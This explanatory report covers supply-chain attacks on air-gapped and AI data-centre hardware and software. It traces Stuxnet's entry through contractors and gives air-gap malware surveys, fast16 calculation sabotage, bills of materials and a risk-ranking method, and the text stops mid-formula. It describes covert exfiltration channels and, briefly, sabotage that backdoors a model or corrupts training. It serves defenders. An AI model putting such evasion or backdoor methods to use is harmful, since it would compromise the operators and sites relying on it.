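# Supply-chain attacks on AI and computing hardware, and how to defend isolated systems against them

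## What a perimeter keeps out and what still has to pass through it

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a product, service or person that the target accepts from a supplier. In computing, the product may be a chip, a server, a program, a software update or, more recently, the file that holds a trained AI model. Governments, armies, utilities and some companies keep their most sensitive computers disconnected from outside networks. The supply chain matters more at these sites than elsewhere because it is one of the few remaining ways for an attacker to get in.

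A perimeter is the physical or network boundary where a site controls what comes in and goes out. It works by refusing whatever the site does not trust. But a working site needs spare parts, corrected software and technicians, and it cannot inspect them completely. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors or more, and a large program has millions of lines of code that the buyer often never sees. The site therefore admits some deliveries because it trusts the sender. The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier, can use such a delivery to get past the perimeter, and the guards and filters there will have nothing irregular to detect.

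A good perimeter is still useful. It narrows the possible attackers from everyone on the internet to the much smaller group who can get access to a delivery, and it makes an attack more expensive.

### What firewalls, air gaps and data diodes stop

A firewall is a device or program that sits between two networks and passes or drops traffic according to rules. The rules specify which addresses may connect and which services they may use, and more elaborate products also examine the content. A firewall stops outsiders from reaching machines that provide no service to them, and it can stop malware inside the network from contacting an unknown server. It does little against attacks that arrive over a permitted connection. If the rules let a server fetch updates from its manufacturer, a malicious update from the manufacturer's own systems will usually pass.

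An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. It blocks remote attacks, because an outsider who knows of a flaw in the system has no network route to it. Malware that gets in some other way can't receive orders or send files over a network. Air gaps are also inconvenient. In *Mind The Gap*, a survey of attacks on isolated networks, Guri (2024) points out that people must still move data in and out, typically by hand on removable media such as USB drives. Software inside also goes out of date, since patches arrive only when somebody brings them in. Some networks are less isolated than their owners believe, and Guri lists configuration mistakes among the ways in, along with portable media, the supply chain and the deception of staff.

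A data diode, a link that carries data one way only, falls between these two. A common design runs an optical fibre from a transmitter to a device that has a receiver and no transmitter, so no software fault can reverse the flow. A diode pointing inward lets a site receive files but lets nothing out over the same link, so it blocks theft by that route but does not stop malware hidden in the files. A power station that wants to send readings to its head office would point the diode outward. Outsiders then cannot send commands in over that link, but malware already inside could send secrets out among the readings. A site that installs one of each has, in effect, rebuilt a two-way connection, and its safety again depends on how well it checks the data crossing it.

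### Three forms of supply-chain attack, and one thing that is not

The simplest supply-chain attack is tampering with a product before it arrives. An attacker may insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Or they may add an implant, which is hardware or code secretly put into a product to gain access or control, perhaps while a server sits in a warehouse. Attackers can tamper with software and model files in the same way. The buyer has one chance to catch the change on arrival, before the altered product becomes part of the site.

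An attacker can also hijack a product's update channel instead of tampering with the product before delivery. Inspection on arrival doesn't protect against this, because the product is clean when the buyer checks it and the supplier's own distribution system delivers a malicious version months later, as happened to customers of the network-management company SolarWinds in 2020. One break-in at the supplier can reach every customer who installs the update, so the attacker does not need to know in advance which customers are worth attacking.

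In the remaining form, a supplier's people or devices carry the malware in. Even if the product and its updates are sound, a maintenance contractor may, perhaps unknowingly, plug in a laptop or USB drive infected elsewhere. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached its isolated target with the help of such contractors.

All three differ from an ordinary vulnerability, which is a mistake that nobody planted. In 2023, for example, attackers exploited such a mistake in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 200 organisations, according to the July 2023 figures that Guri gives. The attackers had changed nothing in what the supplier delivered, though many commentators called the breach a supply-chain attack because the victims shared a supplier. The attackers reached the flaw over the internet, so an air gap would have kept them away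 from it.

The defence depends partly on whether a flaw is a mistake or was planted. Anyone who discovers a mistake can use it, but they must first reach the machine, and the site can fix it by installing a patch. A planted change is already inside and can act on a date or a signal without any connection to its author, and the supplier may not know there is anything to patch. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a careful attacker will write a backdoor (a hidden function that gives access, or makes a system misbehave on a chosen signal) to look like a programmer's mistake. They also work together when a carrier brings malware across the gap and an unpatched mistake on the other side lets it run.

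### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is one or more malicious programs that work together. All 17 ran on Windows, spied on their targets and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical signals, such as sound, heat or radio emissions that malware makes a computer give off. The oldest known sample dates from 2005, and nobody described it publicly until nine years later, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*.

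Most of the frameworks didn't need an accomplice at the isolated site. Malware first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment, and then prepared any USB drive that a user plugged in. An unsuspecting employee carried the drive to the isolated side, and on a later trip carried the stolen files back. A rarer variant involved no connected computer, and the evidence suggested that an accomplice inside handled the drive. More than three-quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious Windows shortcut files or on the feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcuts over the previous decade, but those patches don't protect an isolated machine that nobody has updated.

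About half of the malware frameworks could only send information out, so the attackers had to decide beforehand which files to take and could not correct the malware afterwards.

ESET reported in 2024 that it had found tools belonging to a group known as GoldenJackal at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. In the embassy attack, a USB drive travelled back and forth between an isolated computer and a connected one. The drive carried a description of the isolated computer out to the connected one, the attackers chose programs to suit it, and the drive delivered them on its next trip. By then the user of the isolated computer did not have to click on anything, because the receiving program was already running. For the European target, the group built a second, more modular set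 of tools. ESET considered two such toolsets in five years unusual for a single group. It could not establish how the attackers first got into either organisation. It also never recovered the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, so part of its account of the embassy attack is inference.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 census, but there is one clear addition. In February 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) described a North Korean toolkit that passes commands and stolen files on removable media. It did not name an isolated network that the toolkit had entered. Adding that toolkit and GoldenJackal's two to ESET's 17 gives at least 20, all of which depend on removable drives.

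A simpler case from Japan may be more instructive for a site manager. In September 2026, the Ground Self-Defense Force announced that an infected USB drive in use at its regional headquarters in Itami had never gone through procurement. 三村 (2026) summarises the findings in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*. A member had brought the drive in against the rules, and the headquarters then added it to its equipment register during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, and skipped the virus check that the rules required at every use. They found the malware in February 2025.

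Accounts of the damage differ. CyberInsider, citing a report in the newspaper Nikkei based on leaked documents, describes counterfeit drives, malware with Chinese links and more than 50 affected computers. The defence ministry has described an old-fashioned self-copying program that stole nothing. It has not confirmed any spread or leak, and has not attributed the program to China. Investigators could not trace where the drive came from, but in both accounts it was trusted because it had a registration number.

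USB drives are not the only threat to isolated systems. ESET counted only malware with a covert offline channel for communicating with its operators, which excludes threats such as a chip altered to fail on a certain date. Security companies also learn of new malware mostly through reports that their products send back, and isolated machines send none. ESET acknowledges this, and three of its 17 entries are known only from leaked documents. Not every infected drive is a supply-chain attack in the strict sense, which includes a contractor's drive but not an employee's own drive infected at the office next door. The record supports the general claim that attackers cross air gaps inside things people deliberately carry through, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often a supplier was the source.

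Research on covert signals is active but still confined to the laboratory. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses inaudible sound that a smartwatch picks up, and assumes that malware has already entered, possibly through a supply-chain attack, an insider or an infected drive. *SPECTER* (2026) signals by controlling USB power and aims at small, valuable secrets. The fastest recent example is TrojPix, from Shandong University, which makes a video cable radiate data at up to 8.1 megabits per second, according to SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026). An attacker must get something into the system before using any of these methods to get data out, which is a good reason to spend on securing the entrance before the exits. ESET (2021) similarly recommends disabling USB ports wherever a site can do without them and cleaning every drive before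 it crosses the perimeter.

### What an AI data centre contains, and what an attacker wants from it

An AI data centre takes in far more than USB drives. Its central component is the accelerator, a chip built to do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processors or descendants of them. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards, and a large site has thousands of servers. Each server normally contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off.

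Beneath the operating system, nearly all of these parts run firmware, the software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. A single server therefore contains programs from many companies, most of which its owner did not choose individually. All this hardware is used to produce model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The weights are ordinary data, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

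How much isolation helps depends on whether an attacker wants to steal, sabotage or secure lasting access. Theft requires a way to get data out as well as a way in. The size of model weights is a further obstacle. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills a terabyte, which would take more than eleven days to transmit at TrojPix's peak rate, though somebody could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Cryptographic keys and passwords are small enough to leak through even a very slow channel.

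Sabotage doesn't require getting data back out of an isolated system. Malicious code or a tampered component might damage equipment, spoil a training run by introducing small arithmetic errors, or plant a backdoor in the model. One successful delivery is enough, and guards on outgoing traffic won't detect the attack. Nearly all publicly documented air-gap malware was used for espionage, so the public record is little help in estimating how common sabotage is.

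Lasting access is a foothold that an attacker can use later, and the attacker may not yet have decided whether to steal data or sabotage the system. Firmware suits this purpose well because wiping a server's disks and reinstalling its operating system doesn't change the management controller's firmware. An implant that was in that firmware when the server arrived can still be there afterward.

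## How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant through its contractors

Stuxnet targeted Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in central Iran. The malware became public in 2010, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Because it also spread through thousands of ordinary office computers, researchers could collect copies and reconstruct much of its route, which is rarely possible for an attack on an isolated site.

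A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas. Natanz connected its IR-1 centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Siemens industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard, worked the valves and set the motor speeds. The controllers had no internet connection, but engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, running a Siemens program called Step 7. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that the attackers got in by infecting the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, who carried them past the guards and connected them to the plant's most critical systems.

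### The 2007 version and the pressure attack

In November 2007 somebody submitted a file to a public malware-scanning service, where it attracted no attention. More than five years later, *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, identified the file as the oldest known version of Stuxnet. The attackers had registered its control servers in November 2005, so the project was at least two years old when the file was submitted.

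This version did not exploit any flaw in Windows and spread only through Step 7 projects, the sets of files in which engineers keep a controller's program and settings. If an engineer opened an infected project, the malware installed itself on that computer and then infected other projects on its disk and on any removable drive connected to it. An attacker therefore had to install the malware by hand on an engineer's computer, or get the engineer to open an infected project that arrived on a USB stick or by email. To Langner, the file looked much like a legitimate or pirated Siemens project, except that it lacked a copyright notice.

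The malware targeted the protection system that kept the unreliable IR-1 centrifuges running. This system closed the valves around a centrifuge when it began to vibrate, and vented gas if the pressure rose too far. The 2007 version of the malware took over the system's controllers. It first compared the labels of the valves and sensors with the layout at Natanz, and did nothing if they didn't match. If they matched, it waited about a month for steady operation.

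When the attack began, the code recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and replayed the recording in a loop. Operators in the control room saw a normal plant, and the plant's own control program received the same false readings. Meanwhile, the code closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, including all those at the two ends, where gas normally leaves. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose.

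McDonald and colleagues found that the code allowed for pressures five times the normal level, at which the gas might even turn solid. Langner doubts that the attackers wanted such a disaster, since it would have given them away. The code monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop in time, and he thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early and seemed merely unreliable. The choice of targets fits this view. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that this could have damaged many machines without making the operator suspicious. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the pressure attack ever succeeded.

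### The versions that spread by themselves

On 22 June 2009 the attackers compiled a new version that, besides spreading through project files, could start automatically from a USB stick and copy itself across a local network. ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, which the US government issued in 2010, lists network shares, Siemens database files and a flaw in Windows printing among Stuxnet's routes. Two more versions, in March and April 2010, exploited a flaw in Windows shortcut files, so a USB stick could infect a computer even if the owner had switched off automatic starting.

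Langner infers that by then the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or that the part of the plant they now wanted to attack had been installed by other firms, out of their reach. A worm that copied itself could spread through those firms to the plant.

Among the self-spreading versions of Stuxnet, only those from 2010 had drivers signed with stolen certificates, which made the drivers look like a known company's genuine software. Many accounts, including Langner's, describe the self-spreading Stuxnet as having these certificates from the start. But the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a comparison of the variants by the American security company Symantec, reports that the driver in the June 2009 version was unsigned. The first signed driver dates from 25 January 2010 and used a certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip company. A driver signed with a second firm's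 certificate, JMicron's, appeared in July 2010, the day after the issuer revoked Realtek's.

### Five companies in the infection log

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added that computer's name, its Windows domain and the time to a log inside its own file. Every copy therefore listed the computers it had passed through, back to the first. By February 2011 Symantec had gathered 3,280 copies. It traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, but did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named them, after the company had spent two years collecting files and analysed more than 2,000 of them.

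| Company | Business | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009; 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009; 23 March and 13 May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 7 July 2009 (Kaspersky) or 19 July (Symantec) |
| "Kala", probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

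The first four are the kind of firm that programs controllers for other companies' factories. Kalaye Electric, by contrast, belongs to Iran's atomic energy organisation and developed the IR-1 itself. Kaspersky could not rule out that the victim was another sanctioned company with a similar name.

These firms offered the attackers information as well as access. Stuxnet collected information about Step 7 projects on the computers it infected, and an automation contractor holds drawings and programs for many of its clients' plants. As far as the logs show, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. Kaspersky suggests that stealing information may have been the purpose, at least at Neda.

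The infection at Foolad Technic came about twelve hours after the attackers compiled the file. Kaspersky concludes that a USB stick could hardly have travelled from the attackers to the victim in that time. But Symantec warns that time zones and wrongly set clocks may distort such figures, and even if the figure is right, twelve hours would be enough to send the file electronically to someone nearby, who could then copy it to a stick. The other nine infections came between six and 28 days after compilation. At Kala, Symantec assumed that somebody had plugged one stick into three computers, but two of those infections were recorded only 17 seconds apart, which leaves little time to move a stick between computers unless their clocks were set differently.

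The March 2010 version of the worm, which accounts for 69 per cent of the infections traced in the logs, began spreading at Behpajooh, not Natanz, on 23 March. The first computer's recorded network address changed six days later, which suggests it was a laptop. On 24 April the worm crossed to a network that Kaspersky identifies as most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and by July this branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. This evidence counts against a popular story in which a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz in 2010 on the laptop of an engineer who had connected it to an infected controller. Langner also points out that a laptop cannot catch the worm from an infected controller, because the controller holds only the sabotage code and lacks the part that infects computers.

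By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. Stuxnet did not attack random internet addresses, and Langner attributes its long jumps to contractors moving between clients and to private connections between distant offices. He also assumes that contractors carried the worm from Natanz to other customers. Researchers cannot rule this out from the logs, which come only from recovered copies of the worm, but the outbreak they can trace began at suppliers.

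### The speed attack and the missing centrifuges

The 2009 and 2010 versions still contained the pressure attack but never ran it, because one function was missing. They attacked the motors instead. Langner gives the normal speed of an IR-1 as 63,000 revolutions per minute. The code raised this to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it commanded the rotors to slow to 120, almost a standstill, and then speed up again, which took fifty minutes in all. A rotor vibrates dangerously as it passes through certain speeds, so slowing it and speeding it up again can also break it.

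The code commanded these speeds. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, doubt that the machines had time to reach them. But the upper speed is very close to the aluminium rotor's limit, and they think even the speeds actually reached may have been enough to destroy it.

According to Langner, the 21-second loop of recorded sensor values belonged only to the older pressure attack, though writers on Stuxnet often attribute it to the speed attack. During the speed attack, the code suspended the plant's own control program, so the stored speed values stopped updating and any screen that showed them would have displayed the last normal figure. Symantec instead describes the later versions as saving the earlier motor frequencies and playing them back to Siemens monitoring software, which would also have shown operators normal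 speeds. A comparison by McDonald and colleagues gives Symantec's account some support, since it shows that the later versions intercepted several data-reading functions that the 2007 version did not.

The number of centrifuges Iran lost is uncertain. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimate from the International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 machines, though not all of them were necessarily broken. Officials close to the agency put normal failures at up to ten per cent a year, so 1,000 within a few months was well above the usual rate.

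It is plausible but unproved that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge failures. Poor manufacture could also explain them, although Albright and colleagues ask why the machines would then have taken so long to fail. They could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of motor drive that the speed attack checks for. Production of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic agency said that his people had stopped the virus before it did harm.

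The losses came before the attackers compiled the March 2010 version, so only the June 2009 version, the older one, or one that nobody has recovered could have caused them. The infection at Kala in May 2010 also came too late to have been the route in for the version that did the damage.

### The last step into Natanz

The logs point to the contractors, but Kaspersky said only that using them to get into the plant was "probably successful". Langner takes it as settled that contractors carried the worm inside. In 2010, Albright and colleagues thought the plant's own staff might have carried it in on removable drives from infected personal computers.

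Other reports concern an agent of the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD. In August 2008, almost two years before Stuxnet became public, the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf wrote that the AIVD had run a secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry, and had recently recalled one of its agents. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quotes the passage. *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported from intelligence sources that an Iranian engineer recruited by the AIVD had entered Natanz as a mechanic for a front company. The Times of Israel quotes one source as calling this agent "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

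In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the newspaper de Volkskrant named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer at a transport company in Dubai. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* summarises the report, which says that the AIVD recruited him in 2005. A source told the newspaper that Van Sabben had installed a water pump at Natanz with the malware on it. He died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, and it is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. The reporter was again Huib Modderkolk, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*, so the 2019 and 2024 accounts are not independent.

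Langner responded to the 2024 report that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". He is right about the pump itself, because every known version needs a Windows computer, and the 2007 version also needs Step 7 to open an infected project. A pump might come with a laptop or with project files for its controller, and either could carry the malware. That would make the story possible, but it is a guess. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, told the newspaper that he could not confirm the pump's role because the matter was still secret.

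The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. It told members of parliament that the law requires it to keep the intelligence services' methods secret (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Sneller*, 2024). The parliamentary committee on the intelligence services held an extra meeting with ministers and then saw no reason to ask further questions (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*).

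The 2008 article is the strongest evidence that some Dutch operation existed, because it was written before the details of Stuxnet came out and so could not have been made to fit them. It doesn't mention malware or a pump. It also suggests how both accounts could be true, though this is conjecture. The reports of an agent concern 2007, when a person had to bring the malware in, while the logs concern 2009 and 2010, when it spread by itself. If the attackers had withdrawn their agent by 2008, they would have needed a new carrier. Langner inferred this kind of loss from the code alone.

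### Whether it was a supply-chain attack

"Supply-chain attack" sometimes means only that somebody tampered with a product before delivery. Stuxnet fits that definition poorly. There is no evidence that Siemens shipped altered controllers or an altered copy of Step 7. The malware replaced part of Step 7 on computers it had already infected. Realtek and JMicron lost control of their certificates, but their products did not carry the worm.

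The infected project file is a harder case. Automation contractors often deliver a finished project, so a plant that accepted an infected one accepted a tampered product, even if the contractor didn't know. A pump delivered with malware would be an even clearer example of a tampered product, if that report is true.

No known version of Stuxnet relied on tampered hardware, although Ahmadinejad spoke of software that the attackers "had installed in electronic parts", which, taken literally, would mean that. The Iranian programme did have experience of hardware sabotage. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish motor drives at the Natanz pilot plant, and Langner describes Stuxnet as the digital successor to a longer effort to supply Iran with manipulated equipment.

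Under the broad definition of a supply-chain attack, which includes attacks through a supplier's people and devices, Stuxnet qualifies if a contractor or the front company's mechanic brought it into the plant, but not if a plant employee did. The contractor route has the best support, so the label is probably right, but how Stuxnet entered the plant is the one step nobody has documented. Defenders would have found nothing wrong with the controllers by inspecting them on delivery.

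### Which defences would have mattered

The air gap did mean that the attackers could not count on steering the malware once it was inside, so they had to know the plant in detail and build every decision into the malware beforehand. They also had no way to call the attack off. Langner notes that infected controllers would have carried on even after Iran blocked the worm's connections to its control servers in August 2010.

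The usual precautions would have only partly protected the contractors. The first computer infected at Foolad Technic was named "KASPERSKY" and was apparently running Kaspersky's antivirus software, but antivirus software then looked mainly for known malware, and Stuxnet was new. Switching off automatic starting would have stopped the June 2009 version from spreading by USB drive, but not the 2010 versions, which used a shortcut flaw that Microsoft patched only in August 2010. Prompt patching would have removed one older Windows flaw that another worm had already made notorious, but it would not have stopped infection through Step 7 projects, for which Siemens issued a patch only in 2012.

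The plant had a better chance of stopping Stuxnet at its own entrance, where it could have kept out contractors' laptops, lent contractors computers that never left the site, and accepted only the files they needed to bring. Those files would still have needed checking, since contractors had legitimate reasons to bring project files, which could be infected. According to McDonald and colleagues, an infected project archive contained program code among the engineering data. A filter that admitted only the expected file types might have rejected such an archive without recognising the malware, provided that genuine projects contained no such code. Old archives need the same check, because Symantec was still finding dormant copies of the 2007 version in project files years after it had stopped spreading.

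Allowing only approved programs to run on the engineering computer would have seriously hindered Stuxnet. A ban on unsigned drivers would have affected the June 2009 version but not its signed successors. The controllers accepted whatever Step 7 sent them. The malware hid its additions from any engineer who read the controller code back through an infected computer. Reading the code from a clean computer and comparing it with a stored reference copy would have exposed them. Langner adds that an infected Siemens monitoring system queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have existed, and that a specialist could hardly have missed this traffic. But someone would have had to look, and a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010.

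The last opportunity to notice the attack was in the machine hall, where instruments that did not report through the infected controller would have shown the true pressure or speed. Langner remarks that staff could even have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. By then the damage would have begun. Of all these measures, keeping contractors' devices off the controllers and reading the controllers from a clean computer look the most valuable, because neither required prior knowledge of Stuxnet.

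### fast16 and the sabotage of calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, whereas a tool called fast16, which researchers believe dates from 2005, was built to corrupt calculations. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne disclosed it in April 2026 in *Mystery ShadowBrokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*. One component altered high-precision engineering programs in memory so that they produced wrong results, and another copied the tool across the network. The researchers think the aim was "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer.

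The "5 years" in the title counts from Stuxnet's discovery. The attackers registered Stuxnet's first control servers in November 2005, so the two projects may be about the same age.

The target is less certain than the method. SecurityWeek lists three programs the tool may have targeted, which are LS-DYNA, which simulates physical events, the engineering suite PKPM, and the water-modelling system MOHID. The researchers had not yet matched the tool's rules to the exact program files it altered. There is evidence that Iran used LS-DYNA in nuclear weapons work, but Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis of the sabotage code, treats Iran only as a plausible target. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, is more confident that a state, probably the United States, was behind the tool and that it was used against Iran.

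Paganini's *Fast16* quotes the SentinelOne report's conclusion that such tools threaten very expensive computing work of national importance. Training a large AI model is such work, and it too runs the same software on thousands of machines. Repeating a calculation on the next server would not reveal an error that both share, so a useful check needs a computer whose software arrived by another route.

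## Listing what enters an AI data centre and deciding which attackers to plan for

The attack on Natanz came in through contractors' laptops and engineering files, which a purchasing department would not normally record as deliveries. A site can only check what it knows is arriving, so the defender's first task is to list everything that crosses the perimeter. Because no site can examine all of it closely, the defender must then decide which items deserve the most attention, based partly on who might attack.

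### The inventory

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) divides a data centre into computing equipment, storage, networks, power, cooling and the software that manages the building. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) groups what an AI system depends on into models, data, software, the environment in which the model runs, and hardware. Neither list covers repair visits, but a site needs both because Lee's doesn't include downloaded models and Smith and Ingram's has no obvious place for a cooling pump.

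| What arrives | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | Firmware from many companies, a management controller, memory, disks |
| Network equipment | Switch software, cables, optical connectors |
| Power and cooling equipment | Controllers, sensors, sometimes a link back to the manufacturer |
| Firmware and drivers | New versions for everything above, for years after purchase |
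| Other software | Operating systems, job schedulers, AI libraries and the packages they depend on |
| Models and data | Model weights, the code that loads them, training data from outside |
| Spare parts | The same contents as the original part, often from another seller |
| Service visits | Laptops, USB drives, test instruments and the technician's own access |

Power and cooling equipment is easy to forget because a different department often buys it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation as an attack that defenders neglect. Cooling plants use industrial controllers broadly like the ones Stuxnet attacked, and an attacker who controlled them could shut down a hall of servers without access to the servers themselves.

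*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, reports that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Spare parts therefore arrive constantly, and an inventory made only when a site opens will be wrong within days. Staff have to update it at the entrance as parts arrive.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI sites, calls for each inventory entry to include a contract identifier, a description of the product or service, the system that uses it and a rating of how critical it is. It also calls for operators to investigate their suppliers' suppliers, and the companies that supply those. Recording which machines received each item would help staff find it if a problem with the supplier emerges later. The inventory itself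 needs protection, because a full list of a site's suppliers would save an attacker much of the work that Stuxnet did by collecting engineering files from automation contractors.

### What a bill of materials shows and what it misses

The inventory records what a site accepts. A bill of materials lists the components inside each item, and normally only the supplier can write it. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a device's chips and other parts and who made them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and who made them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* calls an SBOM a "nested inventory" because a program contains libraries that contain other libraries.

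The current reference for software is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies from several other countries. It replaces a 2021 list of minimum elements.

An AI system is also software, so it needs an ordinary SBOM, but an ordinary SBOM doesn't cover the data used to train the model. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain beyond the general elements. Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) lists the guidance's seven clusters as metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties, and dataset properties. These are recommendations, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as the technology does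 (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Bills of materials work best against known problems. When researchers find a flaw in a common library, a site that holds SBOMs can search them and learn the same day which of its products contain that library, instead of having to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

These lists do much less against a planted component. Whoever adds an implant won't list it, and the supplier who writes the list may not know about it. Even a perfect SBOM from Siemens for Step 7 would not have helped Natanz, because Stuxnet altered the program after delivery. An SBOM can also miss a swapped component if it records only names. In December 2022 an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and some computers installed the malicious one. An SBOM that also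 recorded the package's source and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, could have exposed the swap.

But a hash only shows that a file matches what its publisher released. Australia's national cybersecurity centre points out, in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, that such checks miss any change made before publication (ASD's ACSC, 2025). The guidance also tells buyers to require bills of materials for both software and AI, which is still good advice. For hardware, an inspector can compare a circuit board with its hardware bill of materials (HBOM), and an unlisted chip is a reason to stop. This comparison would not reveal a malicious change inside a listed chip.

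### Ranking deliveries with four questions

A long inventory does not show where to start. Four questions give a workable first ranking:

- What can the item control if it is malicious?
- How many machines share it?
- Can the site inspect it?
- Can the site replace it?

This example uses an invented site with 500 servers, each holding eight accelerators from the same manufacturer. The site has no outside network connection, and it trains and runs its own models. Its security staff score each answer from 1 to 3, where 3 is worst. Every number in the table is illustrative.

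| Delivery | Control | Machines sharing it | Difficulty of inspection | Difficulty of replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Accelerator drivers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Management controller firmware | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Cooling controllers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Downloaded model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Technician's laptop | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
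| Power supply for one server | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Accelerators get the highest score for control because the model weights have to be unencrypted inside them during computation, as Thiergart and colleagues note. The management controller gets the same score because it can change a server's start-up settings and install other firmware. Ranking deliveries by price would also put accelerators first, but would put drivers and firmware last because they are usually free.

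The total is an estimate of how much harm an item could do and how hard the harm would be to find and undo. The work shouldn't simply follow the order of the totals. The technician's laptop scores only 8, but the site can remove that delivery by lending technicians a computer that never leaves the building. This costs little, so it should come first. The accelerators score 12, but there may be little the site can do about them beyond testing a sample and limiting what a bad one could reach.

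The scores are also rough. If the downloaded model ran on every server instead of only some, its total would rise to 9, the same as the cooling controllers, so a difference of one point is not meaningful. Adding the scores can also hide one high score among three low ones, so it is sensible to check anything that scores 3 for control, whatever its total.

### The arithmetic of many suppliers

Even careful suppliers add up to a large risk when there are many of them. Suppose a site has *k* suppliers, and in any year an attacker compromises each one with probability *p*. If these events are independent, a given supplier escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

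1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

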